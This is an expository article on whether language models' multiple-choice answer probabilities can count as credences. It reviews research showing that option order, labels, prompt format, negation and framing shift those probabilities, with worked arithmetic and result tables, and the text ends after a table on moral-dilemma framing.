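# Instability of language model answer probabilities under option order, labels and framing

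## What an answer probability is and what a credence would have to be

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Researchers often test these models with multiple-choice questions, and many treat the probabilities of the answer letters as measures of the model's confidence. If the letter B gets a probability of 0.83, the model appears to be 83% confident in the option labelled B. Reordering or relabelling the same options, or rewording the question, can change that probability, sometimes enough to change the answer. Philosophers use *credence* to mean a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether such an unstable probability can be a credence depends on how the model produces it and on what having a credence involves.

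### From prompt to answer probability

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how a model gets from tokens to probabilities. An embedding layer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Tokens with similar uses have vectors that are close together. A stack of processing blocks, the transformer, then revises each vector based on the others. A final layer turns the result into one number, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. A logit can be positive or negative, and a token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

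The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. In a vocabulary of N tokens, a token k with logit x<sub>k</sub> receives the probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive and preserves the order of the logits, and the division makes the values sum to 1. T is the *temperature*, which the user sets. A temperature below 1 exaggerates the differences between tokens, and a temperature above 1 reduces them.

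In training, an algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next in a real text and adjusts the network to make that token more probable. The output is therefore primarily an estimate of how a text continues, and one argument against treating it as a belief starts from this fact.

Suppose that a researcher gives a model this prompt:

```
What is the capital of Australia?
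A. Sydney
B. Canberra
C. Melbourne
D. Perth
Answer:
```

The model computes one probability distribution over its whole vocabulary for the token after "Answer:". According to *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), researchers using models that generate text from left to right usually then extract the logits for A, B, C and D, including variant tokens for the same letter, and take the most probable letter as the answer. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

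| Option | Logit | Probability among all tokens | Rescaled over A to D | Rescaled, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Sydney | 3 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| B. Canberra | 5 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| C. Melbourne | 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| D. Perth | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The four letters have a combined probability of 0.89. The other 0.11 is spread over all other tokens, such as "The" or a line break. To make the four probabilities sum to 1, the researcher divides each by 0.89. The softmax denominator cancels, so the result is the same as applying softmax to the four logits alone.

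The rescaled shares depend only on the differences between logits. At temperature 1, the odds of B against A are e<sup>5−3</sup>, or about 7.4 to 1. Reducing the logit of the letter B by 1 divides its odds against every other letter by e, about 2.7, and lowers its share from 0.83 to 0.64. The effect is the same whether the logit falls because the network holds less information in favour of Canberra or because the letter B is a less common continuation in that place.

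Rescaling also hides how much probability the four letters had in total. If they had shared only a thousandth of the probability, in the same proportions, the rescaled column would be the same, even though the model would almost never have answered with a letter.

### Four readouts

A *readout* is a procedure for getting an answer or a confidence from a model. An *answer probability* is the probability a model gives an answer option, and it usually comes from the option's letter. The letter probability, as in the table, is the letter's rescaled next-token probability. Another readout uses the likelihood of the option text, which is the probability the model gives to the option's words, such as "Canberra", as a continuation of the question. A third uses the sampled answer, which the model writes when software draws tokens from its distribution one after another. The share of repeated runs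 that end in the same answer can serve as a confidence. A fourth uses the stated percentage, such as "80%", that the model writes when asked how confident it is.

Scoring the option text takes more work, because an option can run to many tokens. In the basic version, which *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) sets out, the researcher computes the log-probability of each answer string given the prompt and picks the highest. Every further token multiplies in another number below 1, so long options start at a disadvantage. A common remedy is to take the average per token. For an option with tokens y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>n</sub> after a text x, the score is

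$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) and *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) use this average. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) also corrects for how probable the option's words are without the question, since some phrases are common whatever precedes them.

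*Surface Form Competition* (2021) identified a deeper problem that these repairs do not solve. Many strings can express one idea, and they compete for probability. If the model gives probability to "It's Canberra" or "The city of Canberra", less is left for "Canberra". Giving a string a high probability is therefore not the same as choosing the concept it expresses. The text readout does avoid order effects in the version that *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* describes, because the model receives the question and a single option, without a list or letters. But the model then cannot compare the options, which matters when one of them is "all of the above".

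Sampling a single-letter answer many times reveals little beyond the letter's probability. With plain sampling at temperature 1, the share of runs that give B approaches the probability of B as the number of runs grows. Under other settings, the two can differ. Top-p sampling, for example, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. With p at 0.5, the model in the table would answer B in every run, because the probability of B alone exceeds the threshold, and this perfect consistency would be a result of the setting. Keeling and Street therefore suggest sampling at temperature 1 from the whole distribution when inferring a credence from repeated answers, although they find no positive reason yet to think that the answer shares would then track a credence.

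When a model answers in whole sentences, its answer can differ from the most probable first letter, even if the prompt asks for the letter first. *Look at the Text* (2024) makes this point about models trained to follow instructions. A stated percentage is also generated text. The model has a distribution over the figures it might write, so one run can yield 80% and the next 95%.

### Credence

People act differently on beliefs that they hold equally sincerely. The textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* describes a physicist who believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her brakes will work. She bets her life on the brakes whenever she drives, but would not bet it on fusion. This difference is lost if her attitudes can only be classed as belief, disbelief or suspended judgement. Credences can express it, since hers might be 0.9 for fusion and 0.99999 for the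 brakes.

A credence attaches to a proposition, which is something true or false that a declarative sentence can express. Different sentences can express the same proposition. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of "It is 10°C in Edinburgh" and "It is 50°F in Edinburgh", which describe the same possible state of the world in different units. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in that state has the same credence whichever sentence is used to describe it.

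There are two traditional accounts of what it takes to have a credence. On the *behaviourist* account, a credence is a number that an observer derives from a person's choices. Jackson's *The Cognitive Science of Credence* gives the betting version, in which a person who will pay up to $0.80 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and nothing otherwise, has a credence of 0.8 in rain. More general versions show that if a person's preferences among many options meet certain conditions, the person acts as though maximising expected benefit relative to one set of credences. On the *mentalist* account, a credence is a real psychological state that, together with desires, helps to cause what the person does. Choices are then only evidence of the credence.

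Jackson sets out the main problem for behaviourism. A Zen monk with no preferences could be sure which mountain stands across the valley, yet would refuse every bet. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk, so their choices misrepresent their credences. Epistemologists have largely moved towards treating credences as states of actual people, and these states can be vague or inconsistent.

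Keeling and Street argue that researchers who speak of a model's confidence mean it in the mentalist sense. These researchers rely on stated percentages, repeated answers and output probabilities, whereas a behaviourist would look for consistent patterns of choice. They also often say they want to learn about the model's internal processing. Attributing confidence in this sense presupposes that a credence can exist in a computer as well as in a brain, which Keeling and Street consider plausible but unproven.

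Both accounts leave open which credences are rational. The standard answer is that rational credences obey the axioms of probability. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states three: every credence lies between 0 and 1; a logically necessary proposition has credence 1; and if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their credences. It follows that the credence in a proposition's negation is 1 minus the credence in the proposition.

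It also follows that logically equivalent propositions have equal credence. Let P and Q be equivalent. Then "P or not-Q" is necessary, and P and not-Q cannot both be true, so

$$1 = Cr(P) + Cr(\text{not-}Q) = Cr(P) + 1 - Cr(Q)$$

and therefore Cr(P) = Cr(Q).

When a researcher divides the probabilities of four answer letters by their total, the results always lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Coherent credences in four rival answers would also have these properties, but the division produces them even from arbitrary logits, so they don't show that the model has coherent credences. An informative test of coherence has to compare numbers from different prompts.

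Failing that test would not by itself prove that a model has no credences, since people can have incoherent credences. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) defends the idea that some models have credences, and it treats coherence as a standard that a rational believer should meet, not as part of the definition of credence.

### Invariance and resilience

"Stable credence" can mean two things. One is *invariance*, which is giving the same proposition the same probability when only its presentation changes. Someone who is 70% sure that it is 10°C outside and knows how to convert the units should be 70% sure that it is 50°F.

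A probability is *resilient* if it stays roughly the same when other information arrives. *Credal resilience* illustrates this with two coins, where the credence that the next throw will land heads is 0.5 for each. Somebody has thrown the first coin many times and found it fair, but nobody knows anything about the second. If each coin then lands heads four times in a row, the credence for the first should hardly change and the credence for the second should rise. If the first coin had landed heads in 500 of 1,000 earlier throws, and every possible bias of either coin had seemed equally likely before any throws, the new credences would be 0.502 and 0.83.

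A credence can be invariant without being resilient, and vice versa. The credence of 0.5 in the unknown coin is the same whether the question is about heads or "not tails", but four throws are enough to change it. A person who says 0.8 to the Celsius question and 0.4 to the Fahrenheit question, whatever the forecast, has resilient credences that are not invariant. Low resilience is not a fault in itself, because someone with little evidence should change their credence readily when they get more.

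Invariance has a well-known exception. Mahtani (2024), in *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, describes a man with a high credence that George Orwell is a writer and a low credence that Eric Blair is a writer. They are the same person, but he may not know that. List (2024), in *Probabilistically coherent credences despite opacity*, shows how such credences can still obey the probability axioms. He builds the possibilities from sets of sentences that the believer has not been able to rule out. For this man, one such set contains both "Orwell is a writer" and "Blair is not a writer", so the two names give him different propositions, and he can assign them different credences. List does not extend this exception to "Orwell is a writer" and "Orwell is an author", which anyone who understands the words can see are equivalent.

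A reordered option list belongs with the second case. The prompt states which city each letter stands for, so no information comparable to Blair's pen name is missing. Rewording needs more care, since a new phrase may change the proposition or hide the fact that it is the same. An option's position can also be evidence. A candidate who has noticed that examiners like to put the right answer in the middle has some reason to favour B or C. But that is information about examiners, and if it shifted the letter probability, that probability would be a poor guide to what the candidate believes about Australia.

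Suppose the researcher swaps Sydney and Canberra in the prompt, and the rescaled probability for Canberra, now under A, falls from 0.83 to 0.64. The network's parameters are the same, and it has received no new information about Australia. If 0.83 was the model's credence that Canberra is the capital, there is equal reason to take 0.64 as that credence, but one credence cannot have both values. Keeling and Street raise this problem for equivalent wordings of a question, arguing that a rule that takes the credence from one prompt arbitrarily favours that prompt over others with the same meaning.

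For a mentalist, the discrepancy may mean that the letter measures a real state poorly, that the state changes with the list, or that the model has no such state. For a behaviourist, it means that no single number fits the choices. A bettor who followed these figures would buy a ticket paying $1 if Canberra is the capital of Australia for $0.83 under the first list and sell an identical ticket for $0.64 under the second, losing $0.19 whether or not Canberra is the capital.

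How well the answer probability can serve as a credence depends on the size of the shift. Human credences are rarely exact, so a move from 0.83 to 0.82 would leave a usable approximation. A move to 0.64 leaves Canberra ahead of every other city, so the weaker claim that the model is more confident in Canberra than in Sydney could still be true. If the swap puts Sydney ahead, that claim fails too.

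## How far reordering and relabelling the options move the answer

### Moving every correct answer to one letter

A model that chose options purely by their content would get the same score on a test wherever the correct answers were. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on three benchmarks. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, they rearranged the options so that every correct answer was under A, then did the same for B, C and D. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models in per cent.

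| Model | Original order | All correct at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

Llama-30B scored 27 points higher when the correct answers were all at option A than when they were all at D, while falcon-inst-40B scored 31 points lower. Gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, was 14 points ahead of llama-30B in the original order but fell behind it when every correct answer was at A.

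These swings are due to *selection bias*, a model's tendency to choose certain option letters whatever they stand for. In samples of 1,000 questions with the correct answers spread evenly over the letters, llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. Gpt-3.5-turbo chose C most often, at 32.3%. The frequency of each letter as an answer in the training text doesn't seem to explain the bias on its own, because Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern even among models of different sizes trained on the same data. They suspect that the data, model size and training settings interact. Worked examples in the prompt can reduce the bias, but they can also change which letters a model favours. Llama-30B avoided C without examples and favoured it with five.

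Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with newer models, using 899 questions from Chilean teacher exams. They moved the correct answer to a target position by swapping it with the option there. Some models were biased against choosing D.

Small models can have a much stronger bias. In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Khatun and Brown (2024) asked 26 small open models whether each of 885 statements was true, with the options "Yes", "No", "Unsure / Depends" and "Prefer not to answer". Thirteen models wrote "A" almost every time. When the order of the options was randomised, 11 of the 13 still favoured "A", even when it no longer stood for "Yes". In 17 models, the four letters had a combined probability of practically zero, which rescaling would have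 hidden.

### Letter or position

In an ordinary list, B is always the second option, so a preference for B could come from the letter or from its position. *Token bias* is the part of selection bias caused by the label itself, and *position bias* is the part caused by the option's place in the list. To separate them, Zheng and colleagues changed the labels and kept the questions the same.

Their measure of selection bias starts from the accuracy on the questions whose correct answer is A, then on those whose correct answer is B, and so on. The standard deviation of these accuracies is zero if the model does equally well at every letter. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the results were:

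| Labels | Spread of accuracy over the labels (points) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5.5 | 67.2 |
| a, b, c, d | 6.8 | 67.0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.8 | 65.8 |
| (A), (B), (C), (D) | 8.1 | 66.5 |
| A to D in random order | 5.1 | 63.9 |
| No labels | 1.0 | 66.7 |

When the labels are in random order, such as B, D, A, C from top to bottom, a letter no longer has a fixed position, so position bias should largely disappear from the accuracy at each letter. The spread hardly changed, from 5.5 to 5.1. Without labels, only position bias can remain, and the spread fell to 1.0. Both results suggest that token bias is the main cause in this model, although the scrambled labels also make the prompt unusual and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points.

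Removing the labels had a less consistent effect on other models. It cut the spread from 17.4 to 2.6 for llama-13B, but only from 8.5 to 7.0 for llama-30B. For llama-2-13B the spread rose from 7.5 to 9.6, perhaps because token bias and position bias had partly cancelled each other out.

Removing the labels also changes how the answer is measured. Without letters there are no letter probabilities, so for the open models Zheng and colleagues compared the average likelihood per token of each option's text. A change in the spread may therefore come from the new measure and not from the missing labels. The switch also lowered accuracy, on average over the 20 models, by 2.1 points on MMLU and by 7.0 points on CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge. The comparison is somewhat cleaner for gpt-3.5-turbo, which wrote its answer as text in both conditions, but it too had to write out a whole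 option instead of a letter. The experiment is good evidence that labels matter a great deal in some models, but it doesn't show how much of selection bias in general comes from the letters and how much from the options' positions.

### Uncertainty between the leading options

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, measured how much a model's score could change if someone who knew the answers chose the best or worst option order for each question. On a logical deduction test with three options, GPT-4 scored between 84.2% and 97.3%, and the older InstructGPT between 24.6% and 98.7%. Across five tests and both models, the gap between the best and worst scores ranged from 13 to 74 points.

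Every question that a model gets right in one order and wrong in another adds to this gap. A model that always answered A could score anything from 0 to 100%, depending on where the correct options were placed. An ordinary reshuffle would usually move the score much less, because gains on some questions would offset losses on others.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that an answer changes when the model is uncertain between its two or three leading options and the order favours one of them. They had no direct measure of the models' confidence, so they relied on indirect evidence. Tests with larger gaps also had higher error rates, and more than 60% of the questions that were order-sensitive for GPT-4 were also order-sensitive for InstructGPT. One such question asked what most items in retail stores are even when they are on sale, and its options included both "overpriced" and "expensive".

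When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models answered yes for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions. There is no matching figure for the other questions, so the result could partly reflect a general tendency to answer yes.

### How often answers change and where they land

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, made a much broader measurement using letter probabilities. They tested 41 open-weight checkpoints (saved versions of models that anyone can download) with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their 12 benchmarks have two, four or ten options per question.

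The model answered each question once for every *cyclic ordering* of the options. These orderings are the rotations of the list, so each option appears once in every position. For options w, x, y and z, they are wxyz, zwxy, yzwx and xyzw. The label letter with the highest probability counted as the model's answer.

The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the model chooses a different option when the order changes. A model that answers A under all four orderings has flipped, since A stands for a different option each time. The *positional skew* measures how unevenly the model's answers to flipped questions are spread across the letters.

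Many studies report only one score, such as the spread of letter choices over the whole benchmark. If a model answers A 40% of the time and B, C and D 20% of the time each, the spread is the standard deviation of those four shares. Ok and colleagues prove that under cyclic orderings this spread equals the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew. An invented example with four questions shows why. Each cell gives the letter the model chose, with the option at that letter in brackets.

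| Question | wxyz | zwxy | yzwx | xyzw | Flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (w) | B (w) | C (w) | D (w) | No |
| 2 | C (y) | D (y) | A (y) | B (y) | No |
| 3 | A (w) | A (z) | A (y) | A (x) | Yes |
| 4 | A (w) | B (w) | A (y) | B (y) | Yes |

The model always chooses w on question 1 and y on question 2. Each of these options appears once in each of the four positions, so the model picks each letter once per question. A question whose answer does not flip always gives each letter a 1/4 share, so it cannot make the overall shares uneven.

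Only questions 3 and 4 flip, so the flip rate is two out of four, or 0.5. Their eight answers are six As and two Bs, which gives A, B, C and D shares of 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. A's share is 0.25 among the two questions that don't flip, so its share over the whole table is half of 0.25 plus half of 0.75, or 0.5. The whole-table shares of B, C and D are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125.

In general, let F be the flip rate, K the number of options, g<sub>r</sub> the share of letter r among the answers to flipping questions and f<sub>r</sub> its share among all answers. Then

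$$f_r = (1-F)\,\frac{1}{K} + F\,g_r$$

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

$$f_r - \frac{1}{K} = F\left(g_r - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Each letter's distance from an even share is thus F times its distance among the flipping questions. The standard deviation is the root of the average squared distance, so it shrinks by the same factor:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_r \left(f_r - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2} = F\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_r \left(g_r - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2}$$

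The left side of the equation is the overall spread, and the root on the right is the positional skew. In the example, the skew is 0.306 and the spread is 0.153, exactly half the skew. With four options, the skew reaches its maximum of 0.433 when all answers to the questions that flip fall on one letter.

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any model if every option appears equally often in every position, but it does not explain why a model flips. It shows that a single bias score can be misleading. A flip rate of 0.4 with a skew of 0.05 gives a spread of 0.02, and so does a flip rate of 0.1 with a skew of 0.2. The spread can even be zero when every answer depends on the order, for example if a quarter of the questions always get A, a quarter B, a quarter C and a quarter D.

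Zheng and colleagues' measure has the same weakness. The spread for gpt-3.5-turbo fell from 5.5 to 1.0 without labels, which means that accuracy became more even across positions. The model could still have changed many answers when the options moved, as long as the changes did not favour any one position.

### Which answers change

Ok and colleagues tested eight checkpoints on four benchmarks of four-option questions, using all 24 orderings of the options. On average, the chosen option changed on 38% of questions across the four rotations and on 47% across all 24 orderings. The rate across the rotations cannot exceed the full rate, because the 24 orderings include the four rotations.

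Accuracy also still depends on the position of the correct answers. Across combinations of a checkpoint and a benchmark with four or ten options, accuracy was on average 16.7 points higher when all correct answers were at the best letter than when they were all at the worst. Rotating the options also changed which checkpoint scored higher on a benchmark for 15.4% of pairs of checkpoints.

More accurate models flip less. Across all pairings of a checkpoint with a benchmark, the rank correlation between flip rate and accuracy was −0.95, where −1 would mean that ranking by flip rate exactly reverses ranking by accuracy. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a question can flip only if the model answers it wrongly at least once. If a model answers each four-option question four times and is right 95% of the time, at most 20% of the questions can flip, even if every wrong answer falls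 on a different question.

This ceiling disappears at accuracies of 75% or less, and the correlation among four-option pairings in that range was still −0.88. The ceiling does make order effects harder to find in strong models. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Tamba tested four closed models on every answer order and could detect position bias only at accuracies of roughly 60 to 95%.

Within a benchmark, flips are more common on questions where the two leading options are close in probability in the original order. Ok and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipping question has a smaller gap between those two probabilities than a randomly chosen stable one. The median AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.5 if the gap were uninformative.

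The link between small gaps and changed answers could still be an effect of difficulty, since models tend to have small gaps on questions they get wrong. So Ok and colleagues also looked only at questions that a model answered wrongly in every rotation. On some of these the model switched between wrong options, and on others it kept choosing the same one. The gap still separated the two groups, with a median AUC of 0.76. This result supports Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture much better than their own indirect tests do. It is still a correlation, and Ok and colleagues leave open whether uncertainty inside the model causes the flips.

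One weakness of this evidence is that the gap is itself measured on a list of options, so their order may affect it. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, avoided this by also scoring each option alone. They showed the model the question with a single candidate answer, took the odds of "yes" against "no", and divided each option's odds by the total for all options to get its share, which option order cannot affect. They then gave the open model Qwen3-8B classification questions with 20 options and compared its answers before and after shuffling the options. More than a third of the answers changed when the best option's share was below 0.8, compared with 7% when it was at least 0.999.

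Uncertainty also helps explain why answers are less stable with longer lists of options. On a set of banking queries, shuffling the options changed 4.7% of answers when there were two options and 17.0% when there were 20. As the list grew, the model became less certain on more of the questions.

Positional skew is only weakly related to accuracy (rank correlation −0.33) and instead follows the *letter prior*, an estimate of how much probability a model gives each letter regardless of content. Ok and colleagues estimated this prior on 5% of the questions, then examined the answers that flipped on the remaining questions. These answers leaned towards the letters with higher prior probabilities, with a median cosine similarity of 0.87 on four-option benchmarks (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). When they assigned the prior's values to the wrong letters, the similarity fell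 to −0.10. Dividing the prior out of the probabilities reduces the skew but hardly changes the flip rate. Because each option's letter and position change together in these orderings, the skew cannot be used to distinguish token bias from position bias.

### What a changed answer shows about the probabilities

One question in the study by Ok and colleagues asked which type of energy a radiator gives off. The small model Phi-3-mini answered A in all four rotations. With heat, the correct answer, under A, it was right. In the other three orderings the probabilities, rescaled over the four letters, were:

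| Option under A | Probability of that option | Letter of "heat" | Probability of "heat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| electrical | 0.56 | B | 0.44 |
| solar | 0.56 | C | 0.44 |
| light | 0.68 | D | 0.32 |

In each row the two numbers add up to about 1, so the other two options together had at most 0.01. The probability of "electrical" was therefore 0.56 under A but 0.01 or less under B and C. No single credence that a radiator gives off electrical energy is close to both numbers. The probability of "heat" was steadier in these three lists, between 0.32 and 0.44, and "heat" was always one of the two leading options. The letter A seems to have raised the probability of whichever option it labelled enough to rival "heat".

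A flip can involve a smaller change. It means that one option had more probability than another in one ordering but not in a different one. The ranking of the two therefore depends on the order of the list, but their probabilities may have moved very little.

Suppose a question has two options, and the label A adds a fixed bonus to the logit of the option it labels. If one option would have a probability of 0.51 without the bonus, then with a bonus of 0.1 its probability is 0.53 under A and 0.49 under B, so swapping the options changes the answer. If the option would instead have a probability of 0.95 without the bonus, then with a bonus of 1 its probability is 0.98 under A and 0.87 under B. This change in probability is more than twice as large, but the answer stays the same.

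The flip rate would count the small change from 0.53 to 0.49 but leave out the fall from 0.98 to 0.87, which raises the implied chance that the answer is wrong from 2% to 13%. A stable answer is therefore weak evidence of a stable probability. The same bonus changes a probability most when it is near 0.5, which is one reason to expect flips where the leading options are close.

A fixed bonus for each letter cannot fully explain the effect, because a leading option can lose its lead even when its own letter and position stay the same. In another experiment with 20 options, Huang and colleagues kept the three leading options in place and rearranged only the other 17, which usually had almost no probability when scored alone. This changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers, compared with 17.8% for a full shuffle. For the open model Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 6.0% and 11.0%.

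Flips can also happen when the options' letter probabilities are far apart. Among the questions where a shuffle changed more than a third of Qwen3-8B's answers, the top letter still had an average probability of at least 0.93. Even if the model had given a probability of 1 to every unchanged answer, the changed answers would have averaged about 0.8. An option that loses first place can have a probability of at most 0.5 afterwards, so these flips moved an option's probability by about 0.3 or more on average.

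This is compatible with the AUC of 0.85, which depends only on whether questions whose answers flip have smaller gaps than questions whose answers are stable. A top probability of 0.93 may be a warning sign in a model that usually gives 0.995. Read as a credence, 0.93 would suggest near certainty, even though the answer often changes when the list of options changes.

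## How wording, format and the set of options move the answer

Reordering a list of options leaves the question and the options unchanged. Researchers have also changed the prompt's layout, the question's wording and the options themselves, and some of these changes give the model a different question to answer. The table groups these changes into three kinds.

| Kind of change | Example | What consistent credences require |
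|---|---|---|
| Same proposition and same evidence | "Answer:" becomes "ANSWER -", or "What is the capital of Australia?" becomes "Which city is Australia's capital?" | Each option keeps its probability |
| Reversed question | "Is Canberra the capital?" becomes "Is it false that Canberra is the capital?" | The two probabilities of "yes" sum to 1 |
| Different question or new evidence | The list loses Sydney, or the user adds "I think it's Sydney" | The probabilities may change |

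Changing a question's layout, paraphrasing it or negating it tests whether a model's answer probabilities are consistent, because logic fixes how the probabilities before and after the change should be related. Changing the list of options or adding a hint doesn't test this, because a shift in the probabilities may be the right response to a new question or new evidence.

### Layout and paraphrase

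In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the capitalization, spacing, separators and numbering in prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. For each task they sampled ten formats and compared the best with the worst. The median gap was 7.5 accuracy points, and the largest gap with LLaMA-2-13B was 76. In comparisons between LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, a model that led by at least two points under one format had a 14% chance of trailing by at least two points under another.

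The models answered by ranking the valid options by probability, but these results measure only accuracy. A gap of 7.5 points means that at least 7.5% of the questions went from right to wrong between the two formats. It doesn't show how far any probability moved.

Later work found similar effects from even smaller changes. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between the worked examples in a prompt could shift accuracy by 30 points. Prompt length is an unlikely cause of the format effects in *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which padded its prompts to similar lengths. Its average sensitivity score was 0.391 over all prompts and 0.394 over those whose lengths differed by at most 5%.

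Paraphrases can matter as much as layout. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 accuracy points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. Moral questions often have no agreed answer, so accuracy is not a useful measure for them. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) surveyed 28 models on scenarios with two possible actions, such as slowing down for a pedestrian or speeding up. It instead estimated from their responses how probable each choice was and how consistent it remained across forms of the question.

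Some recent results show almost no effect. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave eight models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, with no added instructions, with an expert persona or with a constrained answer format. No model's accuracy differed significantly between these conditions. The strongest models scored 97–99% in every condition, so at most about 6% of their answers could differ between any two. The small models' results varied too much to establish that the prompts were equivalent. This study, too, recorded only chosen answers.

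In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared the probabilities a model gave to two wordings of the same proposition. They tested the open model Qwen3.8-27B on 160 items, each with three possible labels, and told it that exactly one label applied. In 100 of the items, the label showed whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither ("neutral"), so asking whether the label is "not neutral" is equivalent to asking whether it is "either entailment or contradiction". Li and colleagues took the next-token probabilities of "yes" and "no" and rescaled them to sum to 1. Across all the items, the probability of "yes" differed between the two wordings by 0.106 on average. In 30% of the "either ... or" prompts, however, "yes" and "no" together had less than 0.8 of the probability before rescaling, so the rescaled figures for those prompts leave out more than a fifth of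 it.

### Negation and opposite framings

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 when asked whether a claim is true, it should give "yes" a probability of 0.3 when asked whether the claim is false. This test of coherence is informative only if the two probabilities come from separate prompts. A general preference for the word "yes" would raise their sum above 1, and a preference for "no" would lower it below 1.

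Li and colleagues ran this test on 480 question pairs of the form "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?". They also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a set of answers instead of text.

| Readout | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average of the sum minus 1 | Pairs with "no" to both | Pairs with "yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
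| Qwen3.8-27B, next-token probability | 0.293 | −0.264 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | 0.122 | +0.054 | 10 | 47 |
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 1 | 31 |

Qwen's next-token probabilities favoured "no" for both a statement and its denial in two out of five pairs. When the label was "entailment", "yes" got an average probability of 0.11 for the statement and 0.42 for its denial. The word "not" cannot be the only cause, because the two "yes" probabilities summed to no closer to 1 when the denial took the "either ... or" form. Qwen's stated probabilities erred in the opposite direction, so the model does not lean towards "no" in every readout. Jev's sums came closest to 1, but their deviation was still about five times what random variation between identical requests would produce.

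A failure on negation could be ordinary sensitivity to wording. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, compared the two effects in the probabilities stated by three small open models. They built 24 situations with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. The prompt also gave the model a prior probability and the opinions of its "peers". When Imel and Qi switched the claim from red to blue, they replaced every probability p in the prompt with 1 − p to keep the information the same.

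The sum of the two answers differed from 1 by two to ten times as much as a paraphrase moved an answer. But reversing the claim changes more of the prompt than a paraphrase does, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reversal. Many pairs were perfectly consistent, including 215 of 288 for Qwen3-4B when the prompt included evidence about the outcome. Averaging 80 draws per question reduced Llama-3.2-3B's error only from 0.184 for individual draws to 0.168, so the remaining errors were not mainly sampling noise.

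Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 linked events, including complements, involving a stock's return the next day. Their measure of incoherence equals the smallest x such that moving each probability by at most x would make the whole set coherent. For example, if the probabilities of a claim and its denial sum to 1.2, x is 0.1. Incoherence averaged 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could raise it tenfold.

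A model's answer to a moral dilemma can depend on whether the question proposes an action or opposes it. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, each with a proposal such as "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store", and required them to agree or disagree. Each model answered every prompt 30 times, so the figures below are shares of sampled answers, not token probabilities.

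| Models | Agree with "should" | Agree with "should not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Eight US commercial models | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Four Chinese models | 0.37 | 0.79 | 1.16 |

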